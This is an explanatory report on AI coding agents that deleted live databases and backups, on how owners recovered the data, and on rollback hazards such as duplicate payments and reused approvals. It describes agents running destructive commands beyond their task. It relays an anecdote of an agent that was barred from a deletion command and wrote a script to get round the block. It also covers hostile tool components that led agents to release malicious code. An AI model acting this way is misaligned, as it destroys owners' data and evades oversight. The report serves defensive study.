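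An owner can check whether any single command or password could delete both the data and its backups. Grigorev now exports the nightly backup to S3, Amazon's file storage, outside Terraform's control. S3 keeps earlier versions of deleted files. He has also turned on deletion protection, so AWS won't delete the database until someone turns the setting off. Everything is still in one AWS account, so a powerful enough credential could be used to turn off the protection and delete the exports. He accepts this risk because he works alone. A small shop could remove it at little cost by exporting the data weekly to another company's storage, under a password the agent can't access.

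After the PocketOS case, Railway changed its API to delay every volume deletion by 48 hours. It also delays deletion of the backups. This would have been enough for Crane, who noticed within minutes. It would help less if an agent deleted a rarely visited site at 6 p.m. on a Friday, because the deletion would become final at 6 p.m. on Sunday.

A backup can also survive but fail to restore. A Railway customer in the thread *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected* had backups but could not restore them with the restore function. Staff eventually recovered the data another way and admitted that the normal restore "was never going to work".

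Regular test restores would reveal this in advance. At about 3 a.m. each night, Grigorev's system builds a new database from that night's backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and counts the rows in one table. It then stops the new database, so he pays only for storage, and deletes the previous night's copy. The row count shows that the backup opens, though not that it is complete. The restored database also gives him a recent copy to switch to in an emergency.

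### When the provider can't help

AWS and Railway each had a copy to restore because the deletion removed a whole database or volume. If a command deletes rows inside a running database, the provider may have nothing to restore, since the disk is still there and works normally.

An accidental command removed the main schema of a Railway customer's live database, which held the bookings, customers and financial records of a children's science education business. In the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked for the same help that PocketOS had received. The reply was that PocketOS had lost a volume, an infrastructure event for which Railway keeps safeguards, but that Railway could not roll back a command run inside a database. This explanation is incomplete, because an offsite copy from the day before would have contained the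 records however they were deleted. Perhaps Railway doesn't keep such copies for long, or doesn't offer them for this purpose.

Railway's other answers conflict with Abdelwahab's description of disaster backups. In *Accidental prisma migrate reset on production DB*, its support bot said that the company retains no hidden snapshots. In grygoriiperkhun9075's thread *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing*, an employee said that Railway keeps no automatic backups of volumes apart from the 48-hour grace period. A customer who is first told "no" should therefore ask for an engineer to check, and start rebuilding from other records in the meantime.

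### A recovery procedure

An owner who finds live data missing can take these steps in order.

1. Stop the agent and revoke its credentials with the provider. Ending the session is not enough if a token remains in a file where another session can find it. The PocketOS token covered everything in the account, so the agent could have deleted other volumes next, and Abdelwahab warns that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake. If the live app uses the same password, the owner also has to give the app a new one.

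2. Preserve the logs and any remaining history before anyone restarts or rebuilds anything. The agent's session log shows the exact command and time, which she needs to choose a restore point. In the Supabase case, the command revealed that the live database had served as the shadow database. Grigorev could tell from the AWS event log that a snapshot had existed. docrocket-mad copied the database's files before any restart and was then trying to extract the lost records from the write-ahead log.

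3. Check with the provider which copies exist. Replit's agent was wrong about this, and in the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases the provider's own dashboard showed no recent backup when the provider still had one. The owner should send the ID of the database or volume, the command and the exact time. She should ask specifically about copies that customers can't see and when they expire. A faster support plan may be worth the price, although Grigorev still waited a day for the restore after a 40-minute reply.

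4. Restore to a separate copy. If she has picked the wrong moment, she can then try again. Railway's documentation shows why this matters: restoring a volume backup keeps the old volume but removes every backup newer than the chosen one, so choosing too old a backup can cost her the better ones. Railway's point-in-time recovery for MySQL databases avoids this by building a new database service next to the old one. The copies need clear names, since Grigorev had also created an empty database while he waited and had to be careful not to confuse the two.

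5. Compare the copy with what should be there. She can check the list of tables, the number of rows in each and the date of the newest record. In the Supabase case, row counts for the tables that remained would not have revealed that two others were missing. Grigorev's count of 1,943,200 rows would be better evidence if he had recorded the figure before the deletion.

6. Merge the later records. When Railway recovered the PocketOS database, customers had been working for a day or more with the three-month-old copy. The recovered database would have lacked any bookings they made or re-entered in that time. Newer customers had the opposite problem during the weekend, since the payment company Stripe was still billing them but the old copy had no accounts for them. Crane expected that mismatch to take weeks to sort out, before he knew that the data would come back. An owner who has to run on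 an old backup should keep a list of everything added since.

7. Reconnect the application with new credentials, and turn on backups and deletion protection for the new database first. Grigorev set up backups on the restored database and then deleted the empty one. The old database should stay until the owner is sure that the new one is complete.

### Better models or tighter permissions

Paying for the strongest model available protected neither Crane nor the owner of the Supabase database. Crane expected people to tell him he should have used a better model, so he said that he had used Anthropic's flagship, with explicit safety rules in the project's settings. Three months later, a newer Anthropic model allegedly erased the Supabase database.

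The model can still make a difference. A more careful one could have asked Crane about the credential mismatch, looked at the state file before proposing to destroy everything in it, or followed the warning in Prisma's documentation against using one address for both databases. Claude Code also gave Grigorev the right advice at the start, but he overruled it, and he doesn't blame the model. Better judgement would probably make such deletions rarer, as warning messages did in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

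Tighter permissions would have prevented these deletions whatever the model did. The agent in PocketOS's staging environment could not have deleted the volume without the token. If DataTalks.Club had kept its live platform under separate credentials, the destroy command would have failed there even with the wrong state file. An agent with access only to a test database could not have emptied the production one. Grigorev adds that capable models can find ways around a blocked command. He recalls a post about a Codex agent that was barred from running a deletion command and wrote a Python script to do the same thing. The anecdote is second-hand, but it fits the gaps that Zhong and colleagues found in command filters.

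Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power, but Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace, a project, or one environment within a project. These limits restrict where a token works but don't restrict its actions there, so a token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete its volume. Crane needed a token that could change only domains, and Abdelwahab lists no such token for a customer's own scripts.

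Madden, who leads the engineering team for Prisma's open-source toolkit, blames database tools more than agents. His article promotes a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database. He points out that some error messages name the option that overrides the warning, and an agent trying to finish its task will use it. He is right about the Supabase case, because a comparison command that silently erases a database could mislead a person as easily as an agent. But he concedes that no tool can stop a program that has the production credentials from connecting directly and running any command, which is a strong argument for withholding those credentials from agents.

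Where backups were stored largely determined how much data was lost, though it had no effect on whether the deletions happened. Without Railway's other copies, PocketOS would have lost three months of records except what it could reconstruct. Grigorev thought he could have found a way to finish the course then in progress, but the records of older courses would have been lost permanently. On this evidence, permissions and backup placement mattered more than the choice of model.

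### What a few famous cases can't show

These cases became known because the owners wrote about them and the stories spread. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. *Critical Bug Report*, a user's complaint on Google's developer forum, describes how Google's coding tool Antigravity, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, wiped the Supabase database of a small app. The three cases from 2026 all involved Claude models, but this may only reflect how many people use them for such work.

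The four cases can't establish how often agents delete live data, because nobody has published the number of sessions in which agents had write access to a live database, and nobody knows what share of deletions becomes public. If there were ten million such sessions in the period of the four cases, the rate would be one deletion in 2.5 million sessions if every deletion became public, but one in 2,500 if only one deletion in a thousand did.

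These cases may also give too hopeful a picture of recovery. All four owners got most or all of their data back, but Crane had a very large audience and the attention of Railway's chief executive, which most customers don't have. In the file reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 40% of the cases with a known outcome ended without full recovery, although that sample has its own selection problem. Some publicised cases also end badly. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped a finished season, which could not air as a result.

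Incident lists have the same limits because they draw on public reports. The AI Incident Database entry for the Supabase case consists of the Reddit post and two articles about it, so all three reports rely on one developer's account of what happened. Hosting companies could produce much better figures, since they receive both the deletion requests and the customers' requests for help.

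## Restarting an agent after a rollback

After the files and data are restored, the owner still has to decide when the agent can resume. If the agent paid an invoice or sent an email after the checkpoint, the rollback can remove the record of that action from the agent's conversation without reversing the action itself. The agent may then pay the invoice or send the email again.

### A $500 payment that becomes $1,000

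Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, work through a payment that goes wrong in this way:

1. A user asks an agent to pay Bob $500. The agent's framework has a checkpoint from just before the payment.
2. The model writes a payment request with a random reference, and the bank pays Bob $500.
3. The agent asks another service to confirm the receipt. The reply is malformed, and the agent crashes.
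4. The framework automatically restores the checkpoint, so the agent's conversation now ends before the payment.
5. The model writes the request again, with a new random reference. The bank treats it as a new payment, and $1,000 has left the account.

Each payment looks legitimate in the bank's records, so the mistake is hard to find later. Every further crash and restore can add another $500. In the example, Bob runs the confirmation service, so a dishonest payee could profit from such a crash.

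Payment services normally prevent duplicate payments by checking a reference, which an ordinary program chooses once and sends with every retry. If the service has already processed that reference, it returns the first result and moves no money. This works only if the retry is identical, but a language model writes a new request after a rollback. The text can change even with the model's randomness setting at zero, because of rounding differences in the graphics processors. The bank can't just refuse similar payments, because a customer may really owe Bob $500 twice.

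A better approach is to have the harness supply the reference. It could build the reference from something that stays the same in every attempt, such as the invoice number. After a crash, the harness could also resend the exact request if it had saved the text beforehand. This doesn't help when a user rewinds so that the model will choose differently.

Zheng and colleagues tested the problem with Claude Code, using the open model Qwen3-32B in place of Anthropic's models. They simulated a bank, a cloud provider and an approval service, and the bank checked references for duplicates. All 10 runs with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, compared with none of the 10 runs without a restore. The difference is too large to be chance, although with ten runs the true rate after a restore could be as low as about 74%. Other models might behave differently, and a payment tool that generated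 the reference itself could avoid the problem.

A rollback can also bring back a one-time approval that the agent has already used. In a second test, the restored agent held a used approval for deleting one customer's data and could apply it to another customer. The approval service accepted both attempts at reuse when it checked only the signature, but rejected all attempts when it kept a list of used approvals. This can happen in real products too. A user of HashiCorp's Vault, a program for storing secrets, reported that a single-use token reappeared after a restore from a snapshot.

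The same paper surveys 12 agent frameworks and lists at least 45 reports of problems with the side effects of tool calls, including at least one for each framework. CrewAI users reported emails sent twice, and users of the automation tool n8n reported repeated charges. A maintainer of LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, confirmed that tools can run again when an agent resumes and said the design made this difficult to fix. None of the 12 frameworks guarantees that an external action happens exactly once. Some of the reports describe faults other than duplicate actions after a rollback, such as an undo in Cursor that reverted a different agent's work.

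The proposed remedy, also named ACRFence, would record every irreversible call outside the agent. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with that record. If the two calls meant the same thing, ACRFence would return the recorded result without contacting the service. If they differed in substance, such as in the recipient, it would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of the work. It would also warn the agent about used credentials. Zheng and colleagues did not implement this design, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. The second model could mistake a second instalment of $500 for a repeat of the first.

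### The output commit problem

Distributed-systems researchers have studied a form of this difficulty since the 1980s and call it the "output commit problem". After a crash, all the computers in a network can return to an earlier saved state, but a bank outside the network can't. Before the network sends a payment, it therefore has to save enough information to avoid restarting from a state with no record of that payment.

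This suggests that an agent should record a payment before making it. But if the agent crashes between the two steps, the record lists a payment that never happened, and the agent skips it when it restarts.

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues tested 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources. They tried acting before saving the checkpoint and saving it before acting, and caused a failure between the two steps each time. Acting first, which can lead to a repeated payment, failed in 90 workflows, and saving first, which can lead to a skipped payment, failed in 93. Because the researchers always caused the failure at the worst moment, these figures don't measure how often agents duplicate or skip actions in ordinary use. They show that changing the order is not enough. The harness also needs a way to find out whether the action happened, such as a stable reference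 that the service recognises.

### What stayed inconsistent in five products

Wu and colleagues also used the model DeepSeek-V4 to run 347 benchmark tasks on each of five products: LangGraph, CrewAI, the agents Hermes and Cline, and E2B's sandboxes. In each run, they restored one random checkpoint with the product's own restore function, then looked for five kinds of inconsistency. The table gives the share of runs with each kind.

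| Problem after the rollback | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | All 1,735 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint lacked some of the state the agent needed | 86% | 95% | 73% | 82% | 0% | 67% |
| Restored parts came from different moments | 0% | 0% | 69% | 72% | 0% | 28% |
| Something outside had changed since the checkpoint | 29% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 16% | 11% |
| Repeating the steps gave a different result | 66% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 50% | 68% |
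| An external effect remained without a record of it | 5% | 2% | 3% | 1% | under 1% | 2% |

The first two rows largely reflect what each product's checkpoints cover. E2B had neither problem because it saves files and memory together, while LangGraph and CrewAI don't save the project files. Hermes restores the files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation, and Cline lets users restore the two separately, so the files and conversation can no longer match after a rollback.

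Such mismatches can have serious effects. In three demonstrations, each with a hostile component among the agent's tools or services:

- An agent released a project containing malicious code, because it still had a passing security check for the cleaned version.
- A forwarding rule meant for a test mailbox took effect on a real one.
- One approval led to two payments.

The percentages in the table measure inconsistencies, not accidents. The researchers included any change that could make a task fail or alter its result, but a second attempt that takes a different route may turn out just as well. The products also save checkpoints at different times, so the table doesn't rank them by safety. CrewAI, for instance, has 0% in the third row because its checkpoint came at the start of the task, before the agent depended on anything external.

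The 2% in the last row is probably much too low for agents that pay bills or send messages. Most of the benchmark tasks used local files, test databases or simulated environments, so there were few external effects to lose track of. Agents that often use outside services would have far more chances to repeat an action.

An unrecorded effect can also cause trouble if the agent doesn't repeat it exactly. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that creates a new cloud access key and crashes before recording its identifier. After the rollback, the agent creates another key and manages only that one, while the first stays active and nobody knows to revoke it.

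### Which actions someone can take back

The owner can deal with each leftover effect more easily if she knows what kind of action caused it. In April 2026, Zhai and colleagues proposed four classes:

- **No lasting change.** The agent reads a file or queries a database, and can safely do so again.
- **Exactly reversible.** A second action restores the earlier state, as when someone deletes a file that the agent created.
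- **Repairable by a compensating action.** The customer can cancel a booked ticket for a fee. The idea comes from database research of 1987 on "sagas", long transactions made of steps that each have a compensating step.
- **Irreversible.** The agent deletes the only copy of some data, or a payment has settled.

The November proposal by Waghmare and Sufi has five classes. The extra one, "hard to recover", comes just before irreversible and covers actions whose recovery depends on another person, an outside process or unlimited effort, as well as changes to access and credentials. Under the proposal, an agent may act alone if the action has no effect, and may act and then notify the user if it can restore the old state. It needs approval or a budget agreed in advance for a compensable action. It must ask every time before an action that is hard to recover from, and may never take an irreversible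 one on its own. Unclassified tools count as irreversible.

The April proposal classes email as repairable by a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi's November proposal classes it as irreversible because nobody can make the recipient forget what it contained. The November rule is safer for deciding whether an agent may send email unsupervised. After a rollback, the April classification is more useful, since the owner might otherwise forget that a correction may still help.

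Here are both sets of definitions applied to five common actions:

| Action | April proposal | November proposal | What to do after a rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a customer's record | No lasting change | No effect | Let the agent read it again |
| Editing a project file | Reversible | Restorable with a saved copy, otherwise irreversible | Restore the file but keep later edits |
| Deleting live database rows | Irreversible without a backup | Restorable, hard to recover or irreversible, depending on who has a copy | Recover the rows before the agent resumes |
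| Sending an email | Compensable | Irreversible | Send a correction if needed, and block a second copy |
| Paying an invoice | Irreversible once settled | Compensable if a refund has a known, limited cost; otherwise a stricter class | Check with the bank before anyone pays again |

The right class for an action can change after the agent takes it, because undoing the action can destroy later work, for example in a shared project folder. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the other person's row, so a check that the original state is back can pass even when newer work has been lost. In tests with small artificial files, a merge kept a colleague's later edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when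 they were on the same line.

Whether an unsaved draft survives also depends on the software. When the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab with an unsaved draft in a simple text box, the draft returned in their Chromium and Firefox set-ups but not in Safari. An unsaved draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

A shorter rollback usually leaves fewer effects to sort out. Zhai and colleagues tested agents whose users changed a request partway through a task. One method went back to just before the first lasting action that conflicted with the new request, while another undid everything and started over. A second model scored the results at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, respectively, a difference small enough to be chance. The shorter rollback discarded an average of 0.8 completed actions per run, compared with 11.4 for the full restart. The tools were simulated and the agents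 were responding to changed requests rather than recovering from mistakes, so the results may not apply to mistakes in live systems.

### AgentRewind: going back with a note about the failure

An agent that returns to an earlier state can repeat a mistake if nothing in its conversation warns it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores the conversation and the project files together and adds a note about the failed attempt.

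AgentRewind saves a checkpoint before each decision by the model. The agent can list these checkpoints, choose one and write a note, which typically covers ideas that proved wrong and other approaches to try. AgentRewind then restores the files and removes the conversation after that checkpoint. It takes the earlier messages and tool results from a log instead of running the commands again. Notes accumulate over several rewinds.

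In one task, an agent had to repair a software library, build a catalogue of image files and leave six deliberately damaged files unchanged. It ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before that command and kept its finished repairs. It also received a note about the wrong setting, and it met all ten requirements. An agent that continued without going back met nine, because it could recreate similar damaged files but not the originals. An agent that kept starting over lost its repairs each time and met eight on its last attempt.

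The researchers measured success on 82 long engineering tasks with the model GPT-5.4.

| What the agent did after a failed submission | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continued from the current state | 62.2% |
| Started over with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% |
| Used AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Used AgentRewind without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Used AgentRewind without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
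| Used AgentRewind without the note | 51.2% |

The last row is the most relevant to a restart. Agents that rolled back without a note completed fewer tasks than agents that never rolled back. Restoring the conversation but not the files was even worse.

These results probably overstate the benefit for everyday work. The researchers assembled the tasks themselves, and many include operations that are hard to undo. After each failed submission, a checker described the first requirement the agent had missed, and few users have such a checker. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers made, the agent completed 83.1% of 89 tasks with AgentRewind and 78.7% by continuing, a difference of four tasks that could be due to chance.

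AgentRewind doesn't undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes in programs running outside the workspace. If the agent pays an invoice and then rewinds to before the payment, any record of the payment in its conversation would have to be in the note it writes about why the attempt failed. The model could easily leave the payment out of that note because it went through without trouble.

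### The order for a safe restart

Somebody other than the agent therefore has to keep the record of external effects. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) advises harness developers to keep approvals and the action log in a separate store that the agent can't modify, because a rollback removes part of the conversation. The proposed log also counts how often the agent has used each approval.

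Suppose the shop owner's agent paid a supplier's $500 invoice at 14:12, created an access key for a phone-checking service and emailed a customer. At 14:40 she restores the 14:00 checkpoint. She should keep the agent stopped and turn off automatic retries while she works through these steps.

1. **Read the record of external effects.** She lists every call after 14:00 that could have changed something outside the restored workspace. Calls without a recorded result belong on the list too, because the service may have acted before the reply was lost. If the harness keeps no separate log, she can use a copy of the session log from before the rollback.

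2. **Reconcile the list with the outside services.** She looks for the payment in her bank account by amount, recipient and time, since a second payment would have a different reference. She also checks her sent mail and the phone service's list of keys, which may include a key that the log lacks. If she can't tell whether an action happened, she should block a repeat until the service confirms it either way. This is also the time to request a refund, send a correction or reverse a change, after checking that nobody has built on it since.

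3. **Replace consumed credentials.** The restored workspace may contain a one-time approval that the agent has already used, or a password that she changed after 14:00. She revokes the old approvals, deletes keys that nobody is using and issues new ones where the remaining work needs them. A new payment approval should name the recipient, the amount and the invoice, so that the agent can't apply it to something else.

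4. **Tell the agent what has already happened.** The note should give exact times, amounts and identifiers. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 vague references in agents' saved states, most often "now" and "current state", and such words can refer to something different after a rollback. A useful note would be: "The bank paid invoice 1042, $500, at 14:12 on 6 October. Do not pay it again." A model may still ignore this, so the owner should also withhold the payment tool if the rest of the job doesn't need it.

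5. **Resume from a new checkpoint.** She saves the workspace with the note included, then has the agent rerun any tests or security checks, because earlier passes may apply to files that the rollback replaced. People who run their own model server should also clear its cache for the old session. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which text from an abandoned attempt remained in that cache and changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. If the agent fails again, the owner should return to the new checkpoint, because the one from 14:00 has no record of the payment.
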